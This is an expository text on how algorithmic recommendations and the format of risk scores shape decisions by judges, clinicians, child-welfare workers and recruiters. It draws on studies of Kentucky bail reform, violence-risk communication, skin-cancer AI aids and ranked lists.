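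In Kentucky's bail system, the same risk scores could have led to very different recommendations, depending on the cut-off. In June 2011, a state law began recommending that judges set no money bail for anyone who scored below 14 on a 24-point risk scale. About 90% of cases qualified, although judges had previously set no money bail in only about a third. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. A cut-off of 2 would have pushed them to require money bail more often.

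### Beliefs or blame

A recommendation might change decisions by giving people information. A judge who sees "jail" learns that the software's risk estimate is above some level, and she adjusts her own estimate. If this is the reason, a recommendation should not affect a judge who already knows the prediction behind it.

An explicit recommendation might also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. When a released person commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody finds out how a jailed person would have behaved. If the recommendation was to release, the judge can share the blame with whoever wrote it. She is more exposed if she released the person despite a recommendation to jail. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.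 In New York City, judges have told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) turns the idea into a mathematical model. The judge and the designer of the algorithm want the same outcomes, but each has information the other lacks, since the algorithm draws on thousands of past cases and the judge has heard the defendant answer questions. The designer chooses a rule for making recommendations. The judge then combines the recommendation with what she knows and decides. The model's one unusual assumption is that a mistake is worse for the judge if she made it by going against the recommendation.

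If the software recommends jail and a wrongful release would cost her an extra X, she releases only when

p < N ÷ (N + M + X)

where p is her estimate after taking the recommendation into account. With N = 1 and M = 4, she would release anyone whose risk is below 20% if X were zero. With X = 4 the threshold falls to 11%, so she jails a person whose risk she puts at 15%, even though by her own estimate release would be better for everyone else. A recommendation to release can distort decisions the other way, if she expects extra trouble for jailing someone needlessly against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess think this effect is often weaker because such mistakes rarely come to light.

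The extra cost can come from institutions, since a doctor who departs from recommended practice and harms a patient may face a malpractice suit. It can also come from the reviewer's own psychology, even when nobody else is watching. People tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and a judge may compare her results with what she would have got by following the advice. If she weighs losses in that comparison twice as heavily as equal gains, X equals M, as in the example.

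Unlike the effort of filling in a form, X applies only when a reviewer's override turns out to be wrong, so it doesn't deter her if she is certain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that as X grows without limit, she overrides only when she is certain, so blame deters overrides she is unsure about.

One of their examples lets us calculate the damage. The judge sees one number and the algorithm receives another, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends release when its number is at most one half. If each kind of mistake carries a loss of 1, the error rates are as follows.

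| | Cases decided wrongly |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 25% |
| Judge with recommendation, no extra blame | 12.5% |
| Wrongful release against advice costs her 3 instead of 1 | 14.1% |
| Judge never releases against advice | 18.8% |

Even in the last row, the judge does better than she would alone, but she loses half the benefit of the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation. This can happen when mistakes are likely whatever she does, because her main concern then becomes agreeing with the software.

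They suggest that designers give the distorting recommendation less often, and give none when the software is unsure. In the model, if judges already see the full risk score, an explicit recommendation adds no information and can only distort their decisions. A score may also act as an implicit recommendation, as when a doctor reads a high one as advice to order a test. In such cases, hiding scores near the cut-off can improve decisions.

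McLaughlin and Spiess derived these proposals from a model and did not test them on people. They prove that a "don't know" option lets the judge do at least as well as either she or the software would alone, but the proof assumes that nobody will blame her for a mistake when the software makes no recommendation. Hiding predictions brought no benefit in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, but the participants had much less reason to fear blame than an elected judge has.

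### Bail in Kentucky

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

In 2011 a court officer there scored each arrested person by answering twelve yes-or-no questions. A new offence while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a past felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points. The judge decided on bail within a few minutes.

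The law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It did not change how risk was scored. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". If recommendations only inform judges about risk, the law should not have affected their decisions, since the risk levels were already available. If recommendations shield judges from blame, judges should have set money bail less often for low- and moderate-risk defendants and as often as before for high-risk defendants.

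Albright checked these predictions against about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. In one comparison, Albright measured how decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants changed after the law, using high-risk defendants to estimate the change that would have happened without it. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. The share rose at every score from 0 to 13.

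That comparison is imperfect because someone with no criminal record has little in common with a high-risk defendant. Albright therefore also compares people on either side of the cut-off, where those who scored 13 received the recommendation and those who scored 14 did not. Comparing these two groups only after the law would mislead, because judges also heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and more of the people who scored 14 had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the jump at the cut-off before the law from the jump after it.

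| Jump in the share without money bail | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between high and moderate risk (recommendation added) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between moderate and low risk (no difference in recommendation) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The lower row addresses the remaining problem that the law also required judges to consider the risk levels. Some judges had probably ignored the levels previously, so for them the law introduced a prediction and a recommendation together. Defendants on both sides of the line between low and moderate risk received the same recommendation, so the jump at that line reflects only the label. Before the law, the jump was 80% of its later size, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases.

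Albright then subtracts the part of the 6.2 points that could come from judges who were new to the levels. The label can account for at most 8.1 points at the upper cut-off, and a fifth of that is 1.6. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a relative increase of about 30–40%, since judges set no money bail for only 16% of defendants who scored 14.

Albright's latest abstract gives the same figure. The March 2024 version (Albright 2024) gave a 50% increase for these marginal cases, and some summaries still repeat that number. The 30–40% range reflects uncertainty about who used the risk levels. It doesn't include sampling error, which is considerable because the data include less than three months from before the law. In December 2025 Albright still listed the paper as under revision for a journal.

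### Other reasons the judges might have changed

The Kentucky results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than pass on the software's prediction. They are weaker evidence that concern about blame was the reason. Judges had to give a reason only when they overrode a recommendation, and that requirement may itself have discouraged a few overrides. Some judges may also have felt that they ought to do what the legislature asked, regardless of who would be blamed.

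The recommendations may also have worked by changing judges' beliefs about risk. Judges knew that a defendant was at "moderate" risk but not what probability of misconduct that meant. When the legislature recommended no money bail for this group, a judge could reasonably have concluded that moderate risk was lower than she had thought. Albright's results for the most obvious cases make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among people arrested for minor offences who scored zero, the share without money bail rose by about 15 points, from 66%, even though judges had very little to learn about the danger these people posed.

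Albright cites two other findings consistent with this. Bushway, Owens and Piehl's earlier study of sentencing guidelines found that officials' errors in calculating the recommended sentence affected the sentences judges imposed. David Hausman found that release rates in immigration detention fell by half after the US immigration agency removed recommendations to release, though the agency changed its predictions at the same time.

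If judges fear blame, they should be more likely to follow detention recommendations when voters are watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. An approaching election does not make defendants more dangerous, so a change in beliefs about risk is a poor explanation. However, judges may get tougher before elections even without an algorithm's advice, in which case the recommendation would explain only part of the change.

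McLaughlin and Spiess model blame as an added penalty for mistakes made against the advice, whereas Albright assumes that advice reduces the penalty for mistakes made in line with it. Albright's version is more plausible in Kentucky, because people seldom find out when a judge has mistakenly required money bail from someone harmless. In the bail formula, halving M from 4 to 2 raises the threshold for release from 20% to 33%. A designer could thus increase releases by recommending release in more cases, without making judges afraid to reject the recommendation.

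### Equal scores and unequal effects

The 2024 version of Albright's paper reports that the single statewide cut-off widened the gap between Black and white defendants, though a uniform rule would be expected to make decisions more uniform. Before the law, judges set no money bail for about 30% of low- and moderate-risk defendants of either race. The recommendation raised that share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and the gap appeared even between people with identical scores. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

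Most of the gap came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the estimated gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Suppose one judge hears 900 cases, 5% of them with Black defendants, and another hears 250, 40% of them with Black defendants. After the law, the first judge sets no money bail 20 percentage points more often and the second 5 points more often, with the same increase for Black and white defendants. Across both judges' cases, the rate rises by about 18 points for white defendants and 10 points for Black defendants.

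In Kentucky, judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less. Albright suggests these judges may have expected less political protection from it, which would fit the blame account. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so something else about cities could explain it.

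### Less money bail without much less jail

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk-assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia barely changed incarceration. This is compatible with a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions because the two findings concern different outcomes.

Some defendants given money bail pay it and go home, and for them the recommendation saves money but not time in jail. Albright also counts only the first decision on bail. If a defendant in Kentucky has not paid within 24 hours, the officer informs the court, and the judge can change the terms. Suppose the recommendation spares 15 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants from money bail. If 10 of them would have paid or had their bail lowered within days, only 5 fewer people remain in jail. Because the jail population also includes people the recommendation does not cover, it changes by much less than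 5%.

The percentages also make the effect sound larger than it is. At the cut-off, an increase of 30–40% means about 5 or 6 more people in every 100 avoid money bail. Judges still overrode the recommendation in about half of low- and moderate-risk cases. A recommendation could therefore influence judges and still disappoint a legislature that wanted fewer people in jail.

### Whether the overrides were worth keeping

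In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, extra compliance can only do harm, because the judge uses her own information correctly and every override she gives up would have been worthwhile on average. Real judges may not use their information as well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, another study of bail decisions, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

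If those figures are typical, a little pressure to comply could improve decisions. But blame would put the same pressure on the other 10% of judges, whose overrides do at least as well as the algorithm. Blame also discourages the overrides that judges feel unsure about, and Hua and colleagues' face-matching results showed that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Judges who fear blame are also unlikely to follow the algorithm evenly, because worrying about headlines gives them a reason to follow a recommendation to jail someone but much less reason to follow one to release them. In the election study, the extra compliance meant detaining more people, and Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct. If judges follow only the harsher recommendations, their decisions may not improve even when the software predicts better than they do.

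### "Call for police help" or "risk of violence"

An experiment on emergency calls suggests that people may be able to resist bad advice when it states a risk instead of recommending an action. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they believed he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

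One group had no AI advice. The others saw advice from a language model, which the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to favour the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Half of these groups saw the advice as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other half saw a flag saying that the model had marked the call "for risk of violence", or no flag if the model favoured medical help.

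The results are odds ratios. The odds of calling the police are the chance of calling divided by the chance of not calling, and a ratio of 1 means that the man's race or religion made no difference. If participants called the police on 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police on about 40% of African-American men.

| Odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag |
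|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American compared with white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios in the recommendation column differ significantly from 1. Participants who decided alone showed no clear prejudice, though the summaries stated race and religion so openly that people may have guarded against bias. The model's biased recommendations made participants' decisions biased too, and clinical experience did little to prevent this.

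Adam and colleagues also measured how much the advice itself changed the odds of calling the police when the model favoured doing so.

| Effect of advice favouring the police | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

A ratio of 2.82 would raise a 30% chance of calling the police to about 55%. The confidence intervals for recommendations and flags from the biased model are far apart, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference in influence. The evidence that flags reduced the racial gap is weaker. Among clinicians, the intervals for African-American men overlap a good deal, running from 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and from 0.76 to 1.65 with flags.

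Fear of blame cannot easily explain these results, since the callers were fictitious and no bad outcome could follow. Participants may have disliked the prospect of doing worse than the advice would have done, as in the psychological version of the model. They may also have read "you should" as an answer to the question they faced, much as reviewers seem to read a verdict label.

But the two displays differed in more than their wording. The recommendation stated an action, while the flag stated a danger and left participants to work out the action, although their instructions made that easy. People in the recommendation groups also saw advice on all eight calls, while people in the flag groups saw nothing when the model's output favoured medical help, and they may not have realised what the blank space meant. A blank space is easier to overlook than a sentence about medical help, and this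 alone could have weakened the flag's influence. A fairer test would have displayed "low risk of violence" on those calls.

The flag's weak influence was also a drawback when the model was unbiased. Clinicians gave the unbiased model's flags some weight, but the flags had no significant effect on non-experts, who therefore gained little from the model. Adam and colleagues report which men participants called the police on, but not how often the calls were justified, so their results cannot show which display led to better decisions overall. A display with less influence is safer when the model may have biases that nobody has found yet.

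## How a risk score is displayed

Even when a screen shows a prediction without a recommendation, the format of the prediction may affect the reviewer's decision. If software estimates a 20% chance that a patient will become violent, the screen can display the percentage, the phrase "20 of 100 patients like this one", a score of 8 out of 10 or the words "high risk". All of these can come from the same estimate, but they give the reviewer different information.

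### One estimate in seven forms

Suppose a tool estimates the chance that each of 10,000 people will seriously injure someone within a year. The average risk is 1%. One man's risk is 4%, and 999 other people share that figure. The remaining 9,000 people have risks close to 0.67%. The expected number who will injure someone is then

1,000 × 0.04 + 9,000 × 0.0067 ≈ 40 + 60 = 100

The man's risk could appear on the screen in any of these ways.

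| Display | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| "4% risk" | The chance itself | Whether 4% is unusual |
| "4 of 100 people like him" | A reminder that the estimate describes a group | What makes people "like him" |
| "96% of people like him will not" | The likelier outcome | Whether 96% is unusually low |
| "Four times the average" | A comparison with other people | How high the average is |
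| "Tenth decile" | His rank, in the top tenth | How much his risk differs from a lower rank |
| "High" | A quick way to sort cases | The cut-off, and who chose it |
| A red marker | Visibility in a long list | Everything except the category |

Every row is true. "Four times the average" may make the man seem very dangerous, because it would also be true if the average were 20% and his risk 80%. "96% will not" makes him sound harmless. "High" correctly describes his rank, but 960 of the 1,000 people with that label will injure nobody, and 60 of the 100 people who do injure someone will not have it.

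Under the bail formula, if the choice is between detaining the man and leaving him free, detention at a 4% risk does less expected harm only if an injury is more than 24 times as bad as detaining someone harmless. A reviewer who sees only the word "high" may never ask whether an injury is that much worse.

Deciles have a different weakness. They divide people, ranked by score, into ten equal groups, so a tenth of any population is in the top decile, even if everyone in it is peaceful. In the example, someone in the ninth decile has almost the same risk as someone in the first, although 9 and 1 look far apart. Ranks help an agency that can visit only 1,000 families choose which ones to visit, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person is dangerous enough to detain.

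Several risk tools in use display ranks. The German work *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018) explains that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US courts, sorts defendants into deciles by a raw score whose exact calculation is a trade secret. Allegheny's scores from 1 to 20 are also ranks. Most experiments on wording instead compare percentages, frequencies and category labels.

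### Frequencies and percentages

Much of this research concerns psychiatric patients whom a hospital may keep against their will if they are a danger to others. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. These psychologists and psychiatrists read summaries of hospital patients' cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge, and whether the risk was high, medium or low.

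Clinicians perceived much more risk when they read a patient's dangerousness as a frequency than as the equivalent probability. They were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues think frequencies call up more frightening images. Readers can more easily picture twenty patients attacking people than a 20% chance that one patient will.

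Clinicians also judged the same patients less likely to cause harm when the scale for their own estimates offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. Slovic and Monahan had already reported this effect in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1995). It persisted when clinicians gave frequencies instead of probabilities, and when they received instruction in making such judgements. A review screen that asks for the reviewer's own estimate before displaying the software's can therefore influence that estimate through the options it offers. A scale that starts 1%, 2%, 5% will probably produce lower answers than one that starts 10%, 20%, 30%.

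Clinicians who answered on a frequency scale gave lower estimates on average, but at any given estimate they rated the patient as a higher risk. These effects partly offset each other when the clinician produces the number. When software produces it, the reviewer makes no estimate for the format to lower, so only the increase in perceived risk remains.

In a follow-up, *Communicating violence risk* (2002), Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues surveyed 226 experienced clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. They also varied how vividly the violence was described, because if frequencies work by making violence easier to picture, a vivid description should have the same effect. Both frequencies and vivid descriptions led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

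People who work with violent patients may have more images to call to mind. But a result that appears in only one part of a sample may also be due to chance, and it needs its own replication. All these decisions were hypothetical. In the 2000 survey, 72% of the clinicians did not reply, and those who did may have been particularly interested in the subject. The literature is also small. *Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments*, a University of Alabama thesis, lists only four earlier empirical studies of how risk messages affect decisions or how decision-makers interpret them.

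### What will not happen, and what "medium" means

If mental images explain the effect of frequencies, the choice between "4 of 100 will" and "96 of 100 will not" should also matter, because each directs attention to a different group of people. Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, studied the framing of risk in decisions about holding patients against their will. In these decisions, a hospital has to weigh a small chance of serious harm against the certain loss of someone's freedom. Neither wording is neutral. A designer could display both, as in "4 of 100 will, 96 will not", though this would take a longer line on the screen.

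A reviewer who sees only a category label has to estimate the number herself. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* reports an experiment in which 155 people who had served on criminal juries read an expert's description, in various formats, of a hypothetical defendant's risk. According to the summary in *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, people who read only "medium risk", or only which interventions the defendant needed, severely overestimated his likelihood of violence. Adding examples and visual aids made no difference for people who saw numbers.

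However, the former jurors' decisions on sentencing and release did not differ between formats. Perhaps they based their decisions mainly on the crime and the expert's general tone, and a different estimate of risk would not have changed their minds. The sample of 155 people, spread over several formats, may also have been too small to reveal a moderate difference. A designer can conclude that a bare label misinforms people about the level of risk, but not that replacing it with a percentage will change what they decide.

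Clinicians seem to benefit from a stated likelihood too. In *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005) argue that good forensic decisions put higher-risk cases under closer supervision. They gave 60 forensic clinicians hypothetical cases and found that a summary statement of the likelihood of violent reoffending improved risk communication.

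Labels are hard to avoid altogether because the law often uses them. According to Slovic and Monahan, by the mid-1980s most US states allowed people to be committed if they were "dangerous", while other states referred to the "likelihood" of serious harm. The American Bar Association recommended a test of "substantial risk". None of these words corresponds to a percentage. A judge deciding whether a patient is "dangerous" may mistake a "high risk" label on the screen for the answer to the legal question.

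Someone has to decide where the "high" risk category begins. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* reports that researchers widely agree this is a policy question, not a scientific one, but that nobody had asked policy makers for their choices. The study surveyed 26 judges on which of five risk classes would be their threshold for ordering a short commitment.

A displayed number can also include a human judgement that the reviewer cannot see. Psychologists who testify on whether a sex offender should stay in custody after his prison term sometimes adjust a statistical estimate to fit their clinical opinion. *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* found in an experiment that such adjustments affected whether mock jurors voted to commit the offender. If software displays only the adjusted figure, the reviewer cannot tell how much of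 it comes from the data.

### People one point apart

Courts do not usually randomise the labels on real defendants, and comparing decisions about people with different labels is misleading. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Dane County trial, found that decisions were harsher for people with higher scores. But these people also have longer criminal records, which the judge could read with or without the tool.

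Researchers can estimate the effect of a risk label by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose a tool labels scores of 25 or more "high" and lower scores "medium". People who score 24 and 25 have nearly the same record but get different labels. If judges detain 40% of people who score 24 and 52% of those who score 25, and detention otherwise rises by one percentage point with each point of score, the change of label accounts for about 11 of the 12 percentage points between them. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

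Comparing defendants just below and just above the cut-off of 25 shows the label's effect only if nothing else that affects the decision changes at 25 and nobody adjusts scores to move defendants across it. If the officer who fills in the questionnaire tends to leave out a point for defendants she feels sorry for, those just below the cut-off will attract more sympathy than those just above it. Judges might then release more of them even if the label had no influence.

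Judges may be acting rationally when their decisions jump at the cut-off between two risk labels. If "medium" defendants reoffend 15% of the time on average and "high" ones 40%, a judge who sees only the labels has good reason to treat the two groups differently. She can't tell that two defendants just either side of the cut-off are almost identical, because the display leaves out their exact scores. If the exact score is also on the screen, however, the label adds no information, and a jump is evidence that the word itself influences her.

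The economist Bo Cowgill used this design to study COMPAS. Defendants just above and just below a boundary between COMPAS categories have nearly the same scores, so a jump in detention at the boundary can show that judges respond to the category. It cannot show whether the response improved decisions, how judges would have reacted to a percentage, or what happens to people far from a boundary.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied real sentences in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cut-off leads to a recommendation against prison or jail. For sex offenders, a score above a cut-off raises the top of the recommended sentencing range.

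| | Side of the cut-off | Chance of incarceration | Length of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent offenders | Just below, compared with just above | 6 points lower | About 23% shorter |
| Sex offenders | Just above, compared with just below | 6 points higher | 34% longer |

These differences are large for people who are nearly alike. But the Virginia cut-offs change both the category and the recommended sentence, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that release rates in bail decisions also fall sharply at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention.

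Albright's Kentucky data come closer to isolating the effect of a label. Even before the 2011 law attached recommendations to risk levels, the share of defendants without money bail dropped at both boundaries between levels, though differences in criminal records may explain part of the drop at the upper boundary.

A jump at the cut-off does not measure how a tool changes decisions overall. In Virginia, judges gave shorter sentences to nonviolent offenders with low scores and longer ones to those with high scores, and overall incarceration did not change. Fewer than half of the people recommended for a sentence without prison or jail received one. Judges were often lenient with young offenders despite their high scores, because courts have long treated youth as a mitigating factor. They also appeared to use the scores less over time.

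Virginia's risk scores for sex offenders could only raise the recommended sentencing range, yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths for sex offenders fell after the state introduced them. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low rank protected judges who wanted to be lenient from political attack. They also consider that judges may have learned these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but find this explanation unsatisfying because the tool displayed a ranking and no rate of reoffending. Leniency toward the many defendants without high scores may therefore have outweighed any increase in sentences for the few who had them.

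In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers used the date a Texas county adopted a risk score as a cut-off, comparing defendants booked just before it with those booked just after. After the adoption, judges released more people without requiring money and detained fewer before trial, mainly among poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, though nonviolent reoffending may have risen slightly. This design measures the effect of introducing the whole tool, so it cannot show whether a different display of the score would have produced the same result.

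Interviews suggest that judges use only parts of the display. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes judges thinking aloud as they decided whether to release people before trial. The judges looked first at whether the charge was a felony and at a yes-or-no flag for violence. One judge deferred to the tool's suggestion when the scores were extreme, and another claimed never to look at the recommendations. In training, one judge had been asked to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the tool. Such a request would make a display look more influential than it is.

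Judges may also decide first and cite the score afterwards. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large US criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A "high" label would support such a decision better than "4%". A jump at a cut-off might therefore partly reflect judges who already wanted to detain someone and needed an official reason, which was available at a score of 25 but not at 24.

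### A diagnosis or a single percentage

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested several kinds of output from the same model on 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists, trainee dermatologists and general practitioners. Participants looked at images of pigmented skin lesions and chose one of seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. They answered first without help and then with one of four aids.

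| Aid | Change in accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | From 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| One probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | Improvement | 4.5 seconds |

The single probability failed because it didn't help doctors choose which cancer to name. If the screen shows "84% malignant", the model may have put melanoma at 80% and the two other cancers at 2% each, or all three at 28%. Tschandl and colleagues point out that the same figure might be useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy, which is a yes-or-no decision.

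The experiment compares different amounts of information as well as different ways of displaying it. Seven probabilities contain much more information than one total, unlike "20%" and "20 of 100", which state the same fact. To test the effect of format alone, researchers would have to show the same seven probabilities as numbers to some doctors and as bars or words to others. The similar images also contained plenty of information, but doctors had to infer the diagnosis from the resemblances. Participants opened fewer of these images as the experiment went on.

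The seven probabilities also showed how confident the model was. Participants were more likely to switch to the model's top diagnosis when its probability was far higher than that of their own. They usually kept a different diagnosis only if the model ranked it second or third. Participants may have been judging the image sensibly rather than responding to the numbers, because the model is probably most confident about lesions that are easy to recognise on a second look.

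A further test suggests that the numbers themselves influenced participants. The researchers rearranged the probabilities so that the highest one belonged to a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. Among 155 participants, accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points with the genuine output and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the false one. The false output reduced accuracy at every level of experience, so a display that persuades doctors to accept correct output will also persuade some of them to accept errors.

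Tschandl and colleagues used the speed of an expert's answer as a stand-in for confidence. Experts who seemed confident in their first diagnosis gave it up in 30% of disagreements with the model, compared with 54% when they seemed unsure. They gained nothing from the model when they were confident, because they were usually right already. But in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people who called themselves certain were often wrong, so the advice to trust one's own confidence may apply only to experts.

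Showing a model's confidence in each case seems to affect reviewers more than a general statement about accuracy, which made little difference in Barragan and colleagues' face-matching study. The skin-cancer display gave separate probabilities for each image, so participants could decide case by case whether to follow the model. The two tasks are too different to compare directly. The numbers also showed participants how much less likely the second diagnosis was than the first, which a phrase such as "probably melanoma" would have hidden.

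Most of these diagnoses were made as a test, with no patient awaiting the result. In one part of the study, dermatologists reconsidered suspicious lesions that they had previously examined in person, without knowing that the patients were their own. When shown the seven probabilities, they switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it for 7 of 45 benign lesions. This part was closer to practice, but it included only 11 doctors, and their answers were not used to treat anyone.

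### When the number on the screen is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County showed child-welfare workers some risk scores that were too low or too high. Researchers can use this fault to test whether reviewers resist a wrong number when they have other information. The workers had a phone call and hundreds of records to consider, and their decisions concerned real families, whereas the doctors who followed false probabilities had little to go on besides the image.

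De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals with similar displayed scores but different correct scores. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and about 30% of the rest. If workers had relied on the displayed score alone, they would have screened in both groups at similar rates. They also screened in around 30% of referrals with the lowest displayed scores, but very few referrals whose correct score was that low.

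The investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. After visiting the family, investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals with an underestimated score in that 11-to-15 band, and for 15% of the others. The test is imperfect because the investigator may have relied on the same records as the call worker, but the difference makes it unlikely that workers were departing from the score at random.

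Workers were less successful when the score was too high. Except in the highest band, they treated overestimated referrals much like correctly scored ones. They screened in 57% of the referrals that displayed the "mandatory" label by mistake, compared with 66% of all referrals that displayed it. This is a modest correction, but some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, because a correct score of 17 is not low.

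An underestimate is probably easier to catch, because one old injury report can show a worker that the score is too low, while no single document can show that a family is safe. The supervisor's approval also made it harder to dismiss a case with the label. In Maryland, by contrast, where officials sometimes miscalculated recommended sentences, judges were more likely to follow a mistakenly low recommendation for a violent offence and tended to discount one that was too high. The wrong numbers reviewers accept may depend on which mistake they fear more.

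De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the Allegheny workers did so well, because they were analysing past decisions. They point out that most wrong scores were close to the correct ones and that workers could still open the correct records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might be less able to make them without one.

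The screen showed a score without the data behind it, which may even have helped. If it had listed those inputs, workers might have noticed the false zeros and reported the fault. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, which had the correct figures.

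## The order and selection of options

A score can influence a decision without appearing on the screen, because a designer can use it to determine which options a reviewer sees and in what order. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and the software shows a recruiter only the ten with the highest scores, ranked from highest to lowest. The 390 people left off the list have almost no chance, and the tenth person may get less attention than the first. The designer may also set the order in which the recruiter reviews vacancies, with some in the morning and others at the end of the day. Everyone who applied for the last vacancy is then assessed by a tired recruiter.

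### Being seen and being judged suitable

A simple model from research on web search, the examination model, separates the effect of an option's position from its merits:

chance of being picked = chance of being looked at × chance of being judged suitable once seen

Suppose three applicants are equally good, and the recruiter would shortlist each of them 40% of the time if she read the application.

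| Position | Looked at | Judged suitable once seen | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The recruiter picks the applicant at the top of the list 4.5 times as often as the one at the bottom. Even if the bottom applicant were twice as likely to seem suitable, with a probability of 0.8, the recruiter would pick her only 16% of the time.

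Records of past choices are therefore misleading. Software trained on this recruiter's picks would rate the bottom applicant as the weakest and keep her at the bottom. Dividing each applicant's pick rate by the chance of being looked at corrects the error. For the bottom applicant, this gives 0.08 ÷ 0.2 = 0.4. To estimate the chance of being looked at in each position, a designer can shuffle the list in a random sample of cases. Applicants are then equally good on average in every position, so any difference in average pick rates comes from the position.

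Even a careful reviewer can favour the top of a list. A recruiter who needs only one person may read from the top and stop at the first suitable applicant. If each applicant has a 40% chance of being suitable, independently of the others, she will pick the first 40% of the time, the second 24% and the third about 14%.

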